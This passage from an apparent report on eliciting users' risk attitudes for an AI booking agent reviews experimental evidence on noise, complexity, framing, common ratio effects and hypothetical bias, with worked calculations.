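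Some researchers assign each gamble its own complexity, whatever it is compared with. *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026) defines this complexity as the gamble's distance from a sure amount. This measure may suit questions that ask for a certainty equivalent, but it can't explain why the same gamble is easy to compare with one alternative and hard with another.

### Signs of overload

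*Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) also repeated pairs of gambles and found that people kept changing their answers, but concluded that neither task difficulty nor cognitive load could explain this. The changes were related to conflicts between prominent features of the gambles, such as the probabilities of the best and worst outcomes. This contradicts the difficulty explanation less than it seems to, since excess dissimilarity also measures a conflict between advantages. The paper also suggests that some people vary their answers on purpose. This would matter more to a developer, because a user who deliberately alternates between two flights hasn't made an error, and a clearer question wouldn't stop them.

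Multiple switching in a price list is harder to explain as a deliberate choice, because some of the answers must contradict each other. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues, 2022) cites a study by Hefti and colleagues in which 5.7% of 672 Zurich students switched more than once. Students who solved fewer reasoning puzzles were more likely to do so, though the correlation was modest (−0.21). Caferra and colleagues cite a similar finding by Dave and colleagues, that people who struggled with a list of changing probabilities tended to be weak with numbers.

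In their own experiment, Caferra and colleagues compared two simple formats, each a single pick from an ordered set of coin flips, with two price lists. Each of 97 economics students did one simple format and one price list, in random order. Between a first and a final choice, the students practised for 24 unpaid rounds, rolling a die and writing down the result and the payoff. Twenty-five students completed only one of their two tasks correctly.

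Caferra and colleagues found that students who made more recording errors while practising with a list made more safe choices at the end, even after controlling for the students' first choices. They found no such relationship with the simple formats. This fits the idea that confusion can look like caution, but the effect was small. Each additional error was associated with 0.07 more safe choices, so a shift of one row corresponded to about 15 errors.

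Caferra and colleagues conclude that the lists produced stronger changes in behaviour, but their correlations suggest that choices changed less on the lists. Students' first and final choices had rank correlations of 0.69 and 0.73 on the two lists, compared with 0.34 and 0.37 on the simple formats. Stray answers can average out across the rows of a list but not in a single choice, so the simple formats may give a noisier measurement even if they are easier to understand.

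In *Complexity aversion in risky choices and valuations*, Oberholzer, Olschewski and Scheibehenne (2024) varied only the number of outcomes, matching two-outcome gambles to seven-outcome gambles with the same expected value, spread and skew. Students in Geneva named the lowest price at which they would sell each gamble. Their prices for seven-outcome gambles were typically 31% further from the expected value than their prices for two-outcome gambles, but were not lower on average.

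In a second experiment, with 272 people from a sample resembling the US population, the errors were more basic. Oberholzer and colleagues discarded 14% of the prices because they were above the gamble's best outcome or below its worst, compared with 4% among the students. These participants also avoided complexity somewhat. They priced the seven-outcome gambles about 2.7% lower, and in choices between a complex and a simple gamble, they needed a 7.4% higher expected value to find the complex one equally attractive. The experiment offered higher and lower expected values equally often, so random answers alone should not have produced this preference for simplicity.

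Enke and Shubatt found no such aversion in their much larger dataset. When one option was a sure payment, people were, if anything, more willing to take gambles with more outcomes. Complexity therefore seems to make choices noisier in general, and to lead to avoidance in some formats and among some people. Oberholzer and colleagues think that people avoid the effort of evaluating a long list of outcomes, and that this effort is easy to avoid when a short list is next to it. People who looked at the complex gamble for longer chose it more often, but they may have looked longer because they already liked it.

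Cognitive load has similar effects. Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues describe an experiment by Deck and colleagues in which people under cognitive load did worse at mathematics and appeared more risk-averse. The load may have made them more cautious, or it may have caused errors that looked like caution.

The evidence on fatigue is much weaker. Caferra and colleagues mention tiredness as a possible reason for changed answers, but they couldn't test this because they had no group that repeated the task without practising. Agranov and colleagues gave participants picture puzzles as breaks to reduce fatigue, but didn't measure whether the breaks helped. A developer who plans to ask 80 questions in a row has reason to worry about the quality of the last 20 answers, but has little data on how much worse they will be.

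### Ability affects errors, not risk attitude

If confused answers can look cautious, people who find the questions harder may appear to have a different attitude to risk even if they don't. Studies disagree on whether people with higher cognitive ability are more or less averse to risk. Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues argue that the answer depends on how the researcher built the list.

A 20-row list from a study by Dohmen and colleagues shows how random answers can look like risk aversion. Every row offers a choice between a 50% chance of $300 and a sure payment, which starts at $0 and rises by $10 a row to $190. The gamble's expected value is $150, so a risk-neutral person takes it in the first 15 rows. Someone who answers at random takes it in about 10. If the researcher counts how often this person took the gamble, their certainty equivalent appears to be between $90 and $100, which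 implies a coefficient of risk aversion (γ) of about 0.4.

A person who is only occasionally careless also looks too cautious. Suppose a risk-neutral person answers at random 20% of the time. They will choose wrongly in 10% of the rows, which turns 1.5 of the 15 gamble choices into safe ones and 0.5 of the 5 safe choices into gambles. The number of gamble choices falls from 15 to 14, and the apparent certainty equivalent falls by $10. If the list had more rows where a risk-neutral person would choose the safe option than rows where they would gamble, the same carelessness would make them look fond of risk.

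Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues pooled 62 results from 30 studies, with 18,422 participants, and found no credible association between cognitive ability and risk aversion. The correlations in individual studies depended on whether random answers would make people look cautious, as in 58% of cases, or fond of risk, as in 23%. Andersson and colleagues had already shown this in an experiment that gave each participant two lists of choices, one on which random answers would look cautious and one on which they would look risk-seeking. People with lower cognitive ability answered at random more often, and they looked averse to risk on the first list and fond of it on the second.

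An earlier meta-analysis by Lilleholt found a weak association between ability and risk-taking, and only for gains. It also included tasks in which people learn the odds by trying the gambles. The newer analysis is closer to the questions a developer would ask, and it suggests that developers should not assume weaker reasoners are naturally cautious. Their cautious answers may come from the layout of the questionnaire, and could lead an agent to book only the safest flights for them.

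### How noise becomes a false risk attitude

The same error can arise from a single repeated question, even when the developer fits a proper choice model. Suppose a risk-neutral user chooses between a 50% chance of $20 and a sure $9. The gamble is worth $10 to them, $1 more than the sure amount. With a precision of η = 2, they choose the gamble with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or 88%. If the question is hard for them and η is only 0.2, the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−0.2)), or 55%.

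Now suppose the developer sees that 55% but wrongly keeps η at 2. The certainty equivalent C that fits is the solution to

0.55 = 1/(1 + exp(−2[C − 9]))

The log-odds of 55% are 0.2, so 2(C − 9) = 0.2 and C = $9.10. The developer concludes that the user would accept $9.10 instead of a gamble worth $10 on average, and so is averse to risk. If the sure payment is $11, the gamble is worth $1 less on average and the user takes it 45% of the time. The same calculation then gives C = $10.90, so the user appears to like risk.

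| Sure payment | User's actual η | How often the user takes the gamble | Certainty equivalent inferred with η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | 2 | 88% | $10.00 |
| $9 | 0.2 | 55% | $9.10 |
| $11 | 2 | 12% | $10.00 |
| $11 | 0.2 | 45% | $10.90 |

In general, if S is the sure payment, C* the true certainty equivalent and η* the true precision, the developer infers

C = S + (η*/η)(C* − S)

Here η*/η is 0.1, so the estimate is only a tenth of the way from the sure payment to the user's true value, and it mostly reflects whatever payment the developer happened to offer.

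More answers to the same question don't correct the estimate. With 100 answers, it would be $9.10, give or take 20 cents. With 10,000, the margin would shrink to 2 cents, but the estimate would still be $9.10. The random errors in the answers average out, so the share choosing the gamble settles at 55%. The estimate is wrong because of how the developer converts that share into a certainty equivalent.

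Enke and Shubatt found this pattern in real choices. Using 2,678 problems with a sure payment and no losses, they estimated risk attitude separately for problems where the gamble had the higher expected value and problems where the sure payment was higher. In this report's notation, γ was 0.23 in the first group and −0.04 in the second. For a 50% chance of $20, these values imply certainty equivalents of about $8.13 and $10.27. Many experiments use only the first kind of problem, so Enke and Shubatt suspect that published estimates of aversion to small risks are too high.

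One alternative explanation is that people treat the sure payment as a starting point and judge the gamble's outcomes as gains and losses from it. Enke and Shubatt consider this unlikely, partly because the pattern was similar when both options were gambles. They claim only that noise of this size can hide real risk aversion or produce choices that look like it, not that real risk aversion doesn't exist.

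Balancing the questions helps, and Oberholzer and colleagues recommend it. If half the questions offer $9 and half offer $11, the errors cancel out and the developer infers $10 even with the wrong η, but only because $10 is halfway between the offers. A cautious user with a true certainty equivalent of $8 and the same low precision would appear to have one of about $9.55. Since the developer doesn't know each user's certainty equivalent in advance, a fixed set of questions can't be balanced for everyone.

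Shubatt and Yang predict a related distortion in price lists. When an option is hard to compare with the prices on a list, people's valuations move towards the middle of the list's range. People would value the $20 gamble less if the list of sure payments ran from $0 to $12 than if it ran from $0 to $30. They argue that this distortion can explain some well-known anomalies in how people treat probabilities.

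### Letting the noise vary

The developer's mistake was to assume the wrong η, so one solution is to estimate it for each level of difficulty. Suppose the user takes the gamble 55% of the time against $9 and 45% of the time against $11. The log-odds are 0.2 and −0.2, which gives two equations:

η(C − 9) = 0.2 and η(C − 11) = −0.2

Subtracting the second from the first gives 2η = 0.4, so η is 0.2 and C is $10. The developer gets the right answer, but needs two sure payments and enough repeats to measure both percentages. Few users would answer enough questions for the developer to do this for every kind of gamble.

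A complexity index makes the task more manageable. Enke and Shubatt replace the single η with

η = η₀ + η₁/K

where K is a version of their index that leaves out how close the expected values are. The developer then estimates only one extra number, η₁, for all questions together. When Enke and Shubatt fitted this to their data, assuming that people care only about expected value, η₀ was 0.03 and η₁ was 0.40. Precision is then 0.23 on an easy problem with K = 2 and 0.07 on a hard one with K = 10. If one option is worth $5 more than the other, people choose it 76% of the time in the easy problem and 59% in the hard one.

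Letting the noise vary with complexity, a single addition to the model, improved the fit slightly more than prospect theory did. The expected-value model with constant noise explained 46% of the variation in choices. Adding prospect theory raised this to 58%, adding complexity-dependent noise raised it to 60%, and adding both raised it to 69%. With constant noise, prospect theory predicted too many errors on easy problems and too few on hard ones. Letting the noise depend on the complexity index corrected most of this.

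These are averages over thousands of people, but an agent has to serve one person. Agranov and colleagues found that 39% of people considered the pair with the higher index easy, while 26% spent longer than usual on it and still felt unsure. A developer could take the general relationship between complexity and noise from such a dataset and adjust the overall noise level to fit the user's own repeated answers. That should be better than giving everyone the same η, though it would still be inaccurate for someone who is good with probabilities but confused by losses.

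A lower η also describes only one response to difficulty, choosing more randomly. Georgalos and Nabil (2025), in *Testing Models of Complexity Aversion*, reanalysed choices between gambles with varying numbers of outcomes. A model in which people draw on a set of simple rules best predicted most people's choices, and Georgalos and Nabil infer that people fall back on such rules when gambles become extremely complex. One such rule is to pick the option with the better worst outcome. A user who follows it on the list with a 50% chance of $300 takes every sure payment above zero, even $10. Their answers are perfectly consistent, so the developer would see no sign of noise and conclude that the user is extremely cautious.

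## Which biases shape the answers, and are they mistakes or preferences?

Random errors make people contradict themselves when a question is repeated, but other contradictions are predictable. Most people's answers shift in the same direction when the odds are scaled down, when an outcome is described as a loss, or when they are asked to name a price instead of making a choice. No single risk attitude fits these answers, so a developer has to decide whether the agent should reproduce the contradictions or remove them.

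### The common ratio and common consequence effects

The best-known contradiction comes from *Prospect Theory* (1979), in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 95 people two hypothetical questions. The sums in the questions were in Israeli pounds, but later accounts usually give them in dollars.

| Question | Safer option | Chose it | Riskier option | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,000 for certain | 80% | 80% chance of $4,000 | 20% |
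| 2 | 25% chance of $3,000 | 35% | 20% chance of $4,000 | 65% |

The chances in question 2 are a quarter of those in question 1. People chose the riskier option more often when both chances shrank by the same factor. Economists call this the common ratio effect.

No utility function can produce both majorities. Let the utility of winning nothing be zero, which is harmless because adding a constant to every utility changes no choice. Someone who prefers the sure $3,000 must have

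u(3,000) > 0.8u(4,000)

Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives

0.25u(3,000) > 0.2u(4,000)

This person should therefore take the 25% chance of $3,000 in question 2, but most people took the other option. Since 80% and 65% add up to 145%, at least 45% of the participants must have contradicted expected utility theory.

With the power utility function from earlier sections, taking the sure $3,000 implies a γ above 0.22, and taking the 20% chance of $4,000 implies a γ below 0.22. A developer who offered only sure payments as the safer option would therefore estimate that users are more cautious than a developer who asked only about long shots would.

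Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people do not weight outcomes by their stated probabilities. In a 1992 paper, they estimated the weight that people give to a probability p of a gain as

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

with c at about 0.61. An 80% chance then counts as 61%, a 25% chance as 29% and a 20% chance as 26%. These weights produce both majorities even if utility is proportional to money. In question 1, the risky option is worth about $2,430, less than the sure $3,000. In question 2, the riskier option is worth about $1,040 and the safer one about $870.

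The common consequence effect is a similar contradiction. Kahneman and Tversky offered a sure 2,400 or a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, and 82% took the sure amount. They then removed a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, leaving a choice between a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500, and 83% took the chance of 2,500. This switch violates expected utility theory, because anything the two options share should not affect the choice.

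A developer can't assume that every pair of questions will show these effects. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, re-examined 14,909 observations from 143 experimental designs and found that the effect depended systematically on the design. For example, it was more likely when the experimenter scaled the chances down a lot and when the middle prize was close to the top one, both of which are true of Kahneman and Tversky's questions.

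### Gains, losses and prices

Describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss can reverse a choice. Kahneman and Tversky asked one group to imagine they had received 1,000 and to choose between a sure gain of 500 and a 50% chance of gaining another 1,000. A second group imagined they had received 2,000 and chose between a sure loss of 500 and a 50% chance of losing 1,000. Both groups were choosing between ending up with 1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending up with 1,000 or 2,000. In the first group 84% took the sure option, compared with 31% in the second.

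In Tversky and Kahneman's famous problem about a disease that threatens 600 people, one of the sure options states that 200 people will be saved but doesn't mention the other 400. This incomplete wording doesn't seem to fully explain framing effects, because DeKay (2026) reports in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* that they remain even without it.

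The price people put on something depends on whether they are buying or selling it. Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler (1990) gave some students a mug and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell it. They asked other students how much they would pay for one, and a third group how much money they would find as good as receiving a mug. The median answers were $7.12 from sellers, $2.87 from buyers and $3.12 from the third group. The third group faced the same outcomes as the sellers, a mug or some money, but hadn't been given the mug first. If gambles work the same way, someone naming a selling price for a gamble will look less cautious than someone naming a buying price. A flight agent that asks a traveller "What would you pay to make this ticket refundable?" may get a very different estimate of their caution than if it asks "What discount would you accept to give up the refund?"

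People also contradict themselves when they choose between two gambles and then price them, a pattern called preference reversal. David Grether and Charles Plott (1979) used pairs in which one gamble offered a very good chance of a small prize and the other a modest chance of a large one. In one pair, the safer gamble had a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1. The riskier one had an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $1.50. Their expected values were almost equal, at about $3.86 and $3.85. In the group without incentives, when participants chose the safer gamble, they put a higher price on the riskier one 56% of the time. When they chose the riskier gamble, they put a higher price on the safer one only 11% of the time. The usual explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize.

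The method of asking can also determine whether other biases appear. *Common consequence effects in pricing and choice* found a clear pattern in both buying and selling prices, but not in choices when neither option was certain. *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks* (Schneider and Shor, 2016) found that responses differed systematically depending on whether people chose between options, priced them or rated how happy they would make them. A bias correction estimated from prices may therefore be wrong for choices.

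### The range and order of a price list

Careless answers to a price list can look like a preference for long shots or like caution, depending on the list's range. Suppose users compare a 10% chance of $25 with sure amounts from $0 to $25. Four in five switch to the sure amount at the gamble's expected value of $2.50, and the rest switch at random points that average $12.50. The average valuation is 0.8 × $2.50 + 0.2 × $12.50 = $4.50, so users appear to like long shots. If the list stopped at $10, the average would fall to $3. With a 90% chance of $25 and the original list, the same mix of users has an average valuation of $20.50, below the expected value of $22.50, so they appear to dislike risk.

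The order of the lists matters too. All of Holt and Laury's participants saw a list with small prizes before one with larger prizes. Glenn Harrison and colleagues (2005) varied the order and found that part of the extra caution on the later list came from having answered the earlier one. Holt and Laury then ran a new experiment without this problem and still found more caution with larger real prizes.

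### Removing the risk but keeping the difficulty

The biases above might be real attitudes to risk, or they might come from the difficulty of valuing gambles. To separate the two, Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, described each gamble as 100 boxes of money. For a 90% chance of $25, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 held nothing. The gamble paid a participant the contents of one box opened at random. Its "deterministic mirror", as Oprea calls it, paid the average of all 100 boxes, a certain $22.50. The mirror involves no risk, so valuing it at anything but $22.50 is a mistake.

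In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online used price lists to value gambles and their mirrors. Their valuations of the gambles followed the fourfold pattern. On average, they valued likely gains below their expected value and unlikely gains above it, and they seemed to like risk when a loss was likely and dislike it when a loss was unlikely. The same pattern appeared in the mirrors, about 97% as strongly.

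Oprea also tested loss aversion, a tendency to give losses more weight than gains. Participants chose between $0 and an even chance of losing $10 or winning a larger amount, and they typically required a prize 1.5 to 2 times the possible loss. The mirror of an even chance of losing $10 or winning $14 pays a certain $2, so someone who still requires a prize of at least $15 turns down a sure gain. Loss aversion was about 80% as strong in the mirrors as in the gambles.

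People who showed these patterns more strongly in gambles also tended to show them more strongly in mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% of participants showed the patterns in gambles but not in mirrors. Oprea concluded that the patterns are largely mistakes caused by the difficulty of combining many amounts into one value. Making the arithmetic easier had little effect, so he thinks people avoid the effort of setting up the problem rather than fail at the sums. When university students did the tasks with more training and five times the stakes, the fourfold pattern was weaker in both tasks, and it was 82% as strong in mirrors as in gambles. Loss aversion was 54% as strong in mirrors as in gambles.

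Replacing the price lists with the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, in which people name a price, changed valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did. A developer who wants to know what a 90% chance is worth to a user should therefore worry at least as much about how the question is asked as about the user's attitude to risk.

### Did participants understand the mirrors?

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu (2025) reanalysed the data and argued that the experiment had confused people. Participants had answered questions about an example gamble, with equal chances of $16 and nothing, before valuing the gambles. They had answered the same questions about that gamble's mirror before valuing the mirrors. Seventy-five percent made at least one error. Among the 25% who made none, median valuations of mirrors were at or close to expected value, while median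 valuations of gambles followed prospect theory.

Simonsohn presented further evidence of confusion on the blog Data Colada. About 21% of Oprea's participants valued a worse gamble above a better one, such as a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Some participants may have mistaken the mirrors for gambles. Others may have answered carelessly, which would pull their valuations towards the middle of the list and create a fourfold pattern, as in the example with random switching points.

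Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, argues that the result depends on using medians. When he averaged the valuations of the participants who made no errors, the mirrors still showed both the fourfold pattern and loss aversion. About three quarters of the deviations from expected value were in the direction prospect theory predicts.

These findings are compatible. Suppose ten people value a mirror that pays $2.50. Six answer $2.50, three answer $8 and one answers $1. The median answer is correct at $2.50, but the mean is $4 because most of the errors are too high. Neither number is enough for an agent with one user, because that user may be one of the six who need no correction or one of the three who need a large one.

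The two sides also disagree about what people's errors on the questions measure. Oprea points out that the questions were meant to train people, who had to correct each mistake before continuing. Error rates on the mirror questions fell by more than half during training. He thinks the errors mainly reveal low effort, since people who made more of them also showed stronger prospect-theory patterns in the gambles, where mistaking a mirror for a gamble could have no effect. Oprea describes careless answers in his *Reply to Data Colada* as the kind of behaviour the mirrors were designed to detect.

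This last reply seems right about carelessness but not about misreading. If careless users overvalue long shots in both tasks, their answers about gambles are a poor guide to what they want. But if users mistake the mirrors for gambles, the mirrors provide no evidence of mistakes in real gambles. The critics revised their comment, then still a working paper, in July 2025. They now attribute the correlation between gambles and mirrors to noisy answers as well, as Wu (2025) announced in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*.

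### A separate objection to the inference

Peter Wakker, who works on prospect theory, accepts that riskless questions can produce the same patterns. But in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (Wakker, 2025), he argues that Oprea's findings support prospect theory, contrary to what many readers concluded. Kahneman and Tversky never claimed that the patterns were rational, and they called some of the consequences "normatively unacceptable". They also didn't think the patterns were unique to risk, since they based the theory on general features of perception, such as people's sensitivity to changes in brightness or temperature.

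Part of the disagreement is over the word "preference". Oprea uses it for the ranking of options by how well they would actually serve a person. Wakker uses it, as economists usually do, for whatever ranking the person's choices reveal, including irrational ones. Oprea has since said that he doesn't reject prospect theory as a description of behaviour. They therefore agree that a model can predict a user's choices well and still be a bad guide to what the user should choose, which is the point that matters most to a developer.

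### New data on riskless choices

Larger experiments have since tested whether the patterns remain once people know that the riskless version has no risk. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) collected about 74,000 decisions from more than 4,000 people, who chose between two options instead of filling in price lists. One question offered $25 for certain or an 80% chance of $30. The scaled-down version multiplied both chances by 0.2, giving a 20% chance of $25 or a 16% chance of $30. The riskless versions replaced each gamble with a fixed amount that participants had to work out, such as 0.8 × $30.

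Across all the questions, a person who cared only about expected value would pick the safer option half the time. The table shows how often participants picked it before the scaling, and then the common ratio effect, which is how much that share fell after the scaling. For riskless questions, the "safer" option is the one that matches the safer gamble.

| Version of the experiment | Safer option, risky questions | Common ratio effect, risky | "Safer" option, riskless questions | Apparent common ratio effect, riskless |
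|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, no check before choosing | 76% | 17 points | 64% | 14 points |
| Participants described each option before choosing | 74% | 15 points | 55% | 6 points |
| Reminder that riskless questions involve no risk | 77% | 14 points | 56% | 8 points |
| Same display for both kinds of question, as in Oprea's experiment | 78% | 14 points | 60% | 4 points |
| Same display, with a reminder | 76% | 10 points | 53% | 2 points |

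Caution on risky questions barely changed, while the riskless patterns mostly faded. Participants who had to describe the options first wrongly described a riskless question as risky 12% of the time. The apparent common ratio effect was 23 points in those cases and 4 points in the rest. Bernheim and colleagues also found slightly stronger patterns in the gambles among people who made no comprehension errors. Oprea found the opposite, and his explanation that the errors reflect low effort doesn't fit their result.

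This is good evidence that misreading caused much of the similarity between the two kinds of question. It is weaker evidence against Oprea's original result, because he asked people to value gambles rather than choose between two options. Other experiments with simple choices have produced conflicting results. Oprea cites a study by Ferdinand Vieider in which people treated gambles and mirrors almost identically, while Wu found large differences between them.

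Understanding a question also doesn't guarantee a good answer. In the riskless questions, participants who described both options correctly still made 25% of all the wrong choices. Bernheim and colleagues suspect that some of them didn't trust their arithmetic, so they avoided the option that required a calculation. A flight agent could do that calculation for its user, but it would first have to identify this as the problem.

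### Can noise produce the common ratio effect?

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* that the common ratio effect could come from noise in people's choices. Scaling down the chances brings the options' expected utilities closer together, so under the logit rule people choose less consistently. This is another reason not to treat the effect as a preference, even among people who understood the questions.

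In Kahneman and Tversky's questions, the gap in expected utility shrinks to a quarter of its size from question 1 to question 2. Suppose someone has an 80% chance of taking the sure $3,000 in question 1. The log-odds of that choice are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Dividing by four gives 0.35, which corresponds to taking the safer option 59% of the time in question 2. The person's preference hasn't changed, but a researcher would see a common ratio effect of 21 percentage points.

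Noise of this kind can't fully explain Kahneman and Tversky's result. Dividing a person's log-odds by four reduces the probability of a safe choice by at most about 30% of its value, so a share of 80% couldn't fall below about 56%, even in a group with very different tastes. In question 2, only 35% took the safer option. But noise could explain the smaller effect that Bernheim and colleagues found. Their scaling divides the log-odds by five, which would reduce a share of 74% to about 55% if everyone were alike, and the actual share was 59%.

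McGranaghan and colleagues therefore asked for valuations in both versions of a problem. Someone whose preferences follow expected utility theory should be indifferent at the same amount in both. Noise may shift individual valuations, but under common assumptions it shouldn't create a systematic difference between the two versions. Among 900 participants, they found no systematic common ratio preference.

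Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, reached the opposite conclusion. They used a method that makes weaker assumptions about noise and found systematic preferences behind both effects. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, then studied a wider range of gambles and found patterns that the leading alternatives to expected utility theory can't explain. They propose a new model based on the appeal of "upside potential". The evidence no longer justifies treating every common ratio effect as noise, but a user who shows one may not have a stable preference for certainty.

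### Should an agent copy the bias?

Suppose a user gives the majority's answers to Kahneman and Tversky's questions, and an agent must choose for them between a sure $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000. An agent that copies the user's probability weights takes the $3,000. An agent that corrects the weights and treats the user's utility as proportional to money takes the gamble, which is worth $200 more on average. If the user underestimates what an 80% chance is worth, copying their weights gives up that $200 without benefiting them. But if the user values certainty and knows what it costs, correcting their weights exposes them to a 20% chance of getting nothing, against their wishes.

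Bernheim and colleagues call a choice "improvable" if someone with the same information and goals, but a perfect ability to find the best option, would choose differently. A user who takes a shortcut to save effort may be acting sensibly, but the choice can still be improvable, and finding the best option is what people want an agent for. Bernheim and colleagues set a high standard of proof for calling a choice improvable, because they consider it worse to dismiss a sound choice than to miss a flawed one.

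In *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, Enke and Graeber (2026) describe two users who are both unsure of their choices. One knows how much they dislike risk but can't work out which option suits them best. The other could do the calculation but doesn't know how much they dislike risk. An agent can help the first user by calculating. It can't improve on the second user's choice without learning more about them, because it doesn't know how much they dislike risk either. Enke and Graeber suggest that many supposed anomalies are reasonable responses to this kind of uncertainty, rather than mistakes or unusual tastes.

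Asking users how confident they are doesn't reliably show which choices to correct. In the main experiment by Bernheim and colleagues, people took the safer option 78% of the time when their confidence was at least 50 out of 100, but only 43% of the time when it was lower. Correcting the low-confidence choices would therefore mostly mean correcting risky choices. In a follow-up, many people explained their low confidence by saying that they couldn't know what they would receive. Bernheim and colleagues took this to mean that participants were reporting the gamble's risk, not doubts about their decision. But Enke and Graeber asked people who gave this as their main reason what they had meant, and 74% said that not knowing the payment made them unsure which option they preferred. Low confidence may indicate real doubt, but the agent can't infer from it which option is better.

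Framing and pricing effects are easier to classify as errors than the common ratio effect. A user can't sensibly prefer a sure 1,500 to an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000 when the question mentions gains, then prefer the gamble when it mentions losses. But the contradiction doesn't show which answer to keep. A developer who kept the cautious answer because it seemed more prudent would replace the user's attitude to risk with their own.

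### Correcting utilities with prospect theory

Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Wakker (2001) proposed a way to resolve such contradictions in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*. They use prospect theory to explain a person's answers and remove the distortions it describes, then use expected utility theory to recommend a decision.

Suppose a user says that a 50% chance of $100, and otherwise nothing, is worth $42. Set the utility of $100 at 1 and the utility of nothing at 0. Taking the probability at face value gives

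u(42) = 0.5

which implies a γ of about 0.2. But with the weights that Tversky and Kahneman estimated, people treat a 50% chance as 42%, so the corrected equation is

u(42) = w(0.5) = 0.42

The user's utility is now proportional to money (γ = 0). They appeared cautious only because they gave too little weight to a 50% chance.

A second kind of question asks how likely the $100 must be before the user would give up a sure $50. Suppose the answer is 80%. Without correction, u(50) = 0.8 and γ is about 0.68, so the same user now looks much more cautious. Bleichrodt and colleagues attribute the difference partly to loss aversion. A user who already thinks of the $50 as theirs sees $100 as a gain and nothing as a loss. If losses count λ times as much as gains, the user is indifferent when

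w⁺(p)[u(100) − u(50)] = λw⁻(1 − p)[u(50) − u(0)]

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the weights for gains and losses. Solving for the utility of $50 gives

u(50) = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + λw⁻(1 − p)]

Tversky and Kahneman estimated λ at 2.25. An 80% chance of a gain counts as 0.61 and a 20% chance of a loss as 0.26. With these values, u(50) is about 0.51 and γ about 0.03, and the two answers now agree. The correction also removed the discrepancy between the two kinds of question in Bleichrodt and colleagues' experiment.

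The method makes several strong assumptions:

- Expected utility theory is the right standard for the user's decisions.
- Prospect theory describes how the user departs from it.
- The user treats the sure amount as the starting point in the second kind of question.
- Average estimates of the weights and of loss aversion fit this particular user.

Bleichrodt and colleagues prefer to discuss contradictions with the person, and use formulas that correct for bias only when that isn't possible. An AI agent can ask its user about a contradiction, so it has less justification for correcting the answers without telling them.

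The last assumption is especially risky for an agent with one user, because Tversky and Kahneman's estimates are medians from 25 graduate students. If another user takes probabilities at face value and values the 50% chance of $100 at $42 because they dislike risk, the correction removes a real preference. Offered a sure $45 instead of the gamble, this user would take the money, but an agent using the corrected utilities would choose the gamble.

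Treating expected utility theory as the right standard is a philosophical assumption, and Buchak rejects it. In Buchak's risk-weighted theory, some but not all probability weighting is a reasonable attitude to risk, so a correction that removed all of it would remove part of what the agent was supposed to learn. The cautious person from earlier sections, who squares probabilities and values money at face value, takes the safer option in both of Kahneman and Tversky's questions, so an agent could respect that person's caution without copying the common ratio effect.

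## Do people choose differently when the outcome is real?

Kahneman and Tversky based prospect theory on imaginary choices, many of them about sums as large as a month's median income in Israel. They doubted that small laboratory gambles could show how people decide about so much money. They assumed instead that "people often know how they would behave in actual situations of choice" and have no special reason to hide it. A developer who asks a user about imaginary flights makes the same assumption. If it is wrong, the answers will show hypothetical bias, a difference between what people choose in imaginary cases and in real ones.

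### Holt and Laury's test

Holt and Laury tested whether people choose differently when the prizes are real in a 2002 experiment. After filling in the ten-row price list with prizes of up to $3.85, participants saw the list again with every prize multiplied by 20, 50 or 90. At 90 times, the safer option paid $180 or $144 and the riskier one $346.50 or $9. Of the 212 participants, 130 filled in the larger list twice, first with imaginary prizes and then for cash. A die roll selected one row of each paid list, and participants played the option they had chosen in that row. To enter the large paid round, they had to give up their winnings from the small one, and everyone agreed.

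The table shows the average number of safe choices these 130 people made. A risk-neutral person makes four.

| Larger prizes | People | Small prizes, paid | Larger prizes, imaginary | Larger prizes, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 93 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| 50 times | 19 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 times | 18 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

People became much more cautious when the prizes were raised and the money was real, but hardly changed their answers when it was imaginary. At 20 times the original prizes, 44 of the 93 people were more cautious with real money than with imaginary money, and only 7 were less cautious. At 90 times, 6 of the 18 people took the safe option in every real-money row except the last, where the riskier option was certain to pay more. In row 9, those six gave up $136 of expected value to avoid a 10% chance of getting only $9.

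To describe the paid choices, Holt and Laury fitted a utility function whose relative risk aversion rises with the amount of money x:

relative risk aversion = r + a(1 − r)x^(1−r)

With the estimates of 0.269 for r and 0.029 for a, relative risk aversion is about 0.30 at $2, 0.58 at $40 and 1.21 at $180. A developer who fitted the same function to the hypothetical choices would find almost no increase as the amounts grew.

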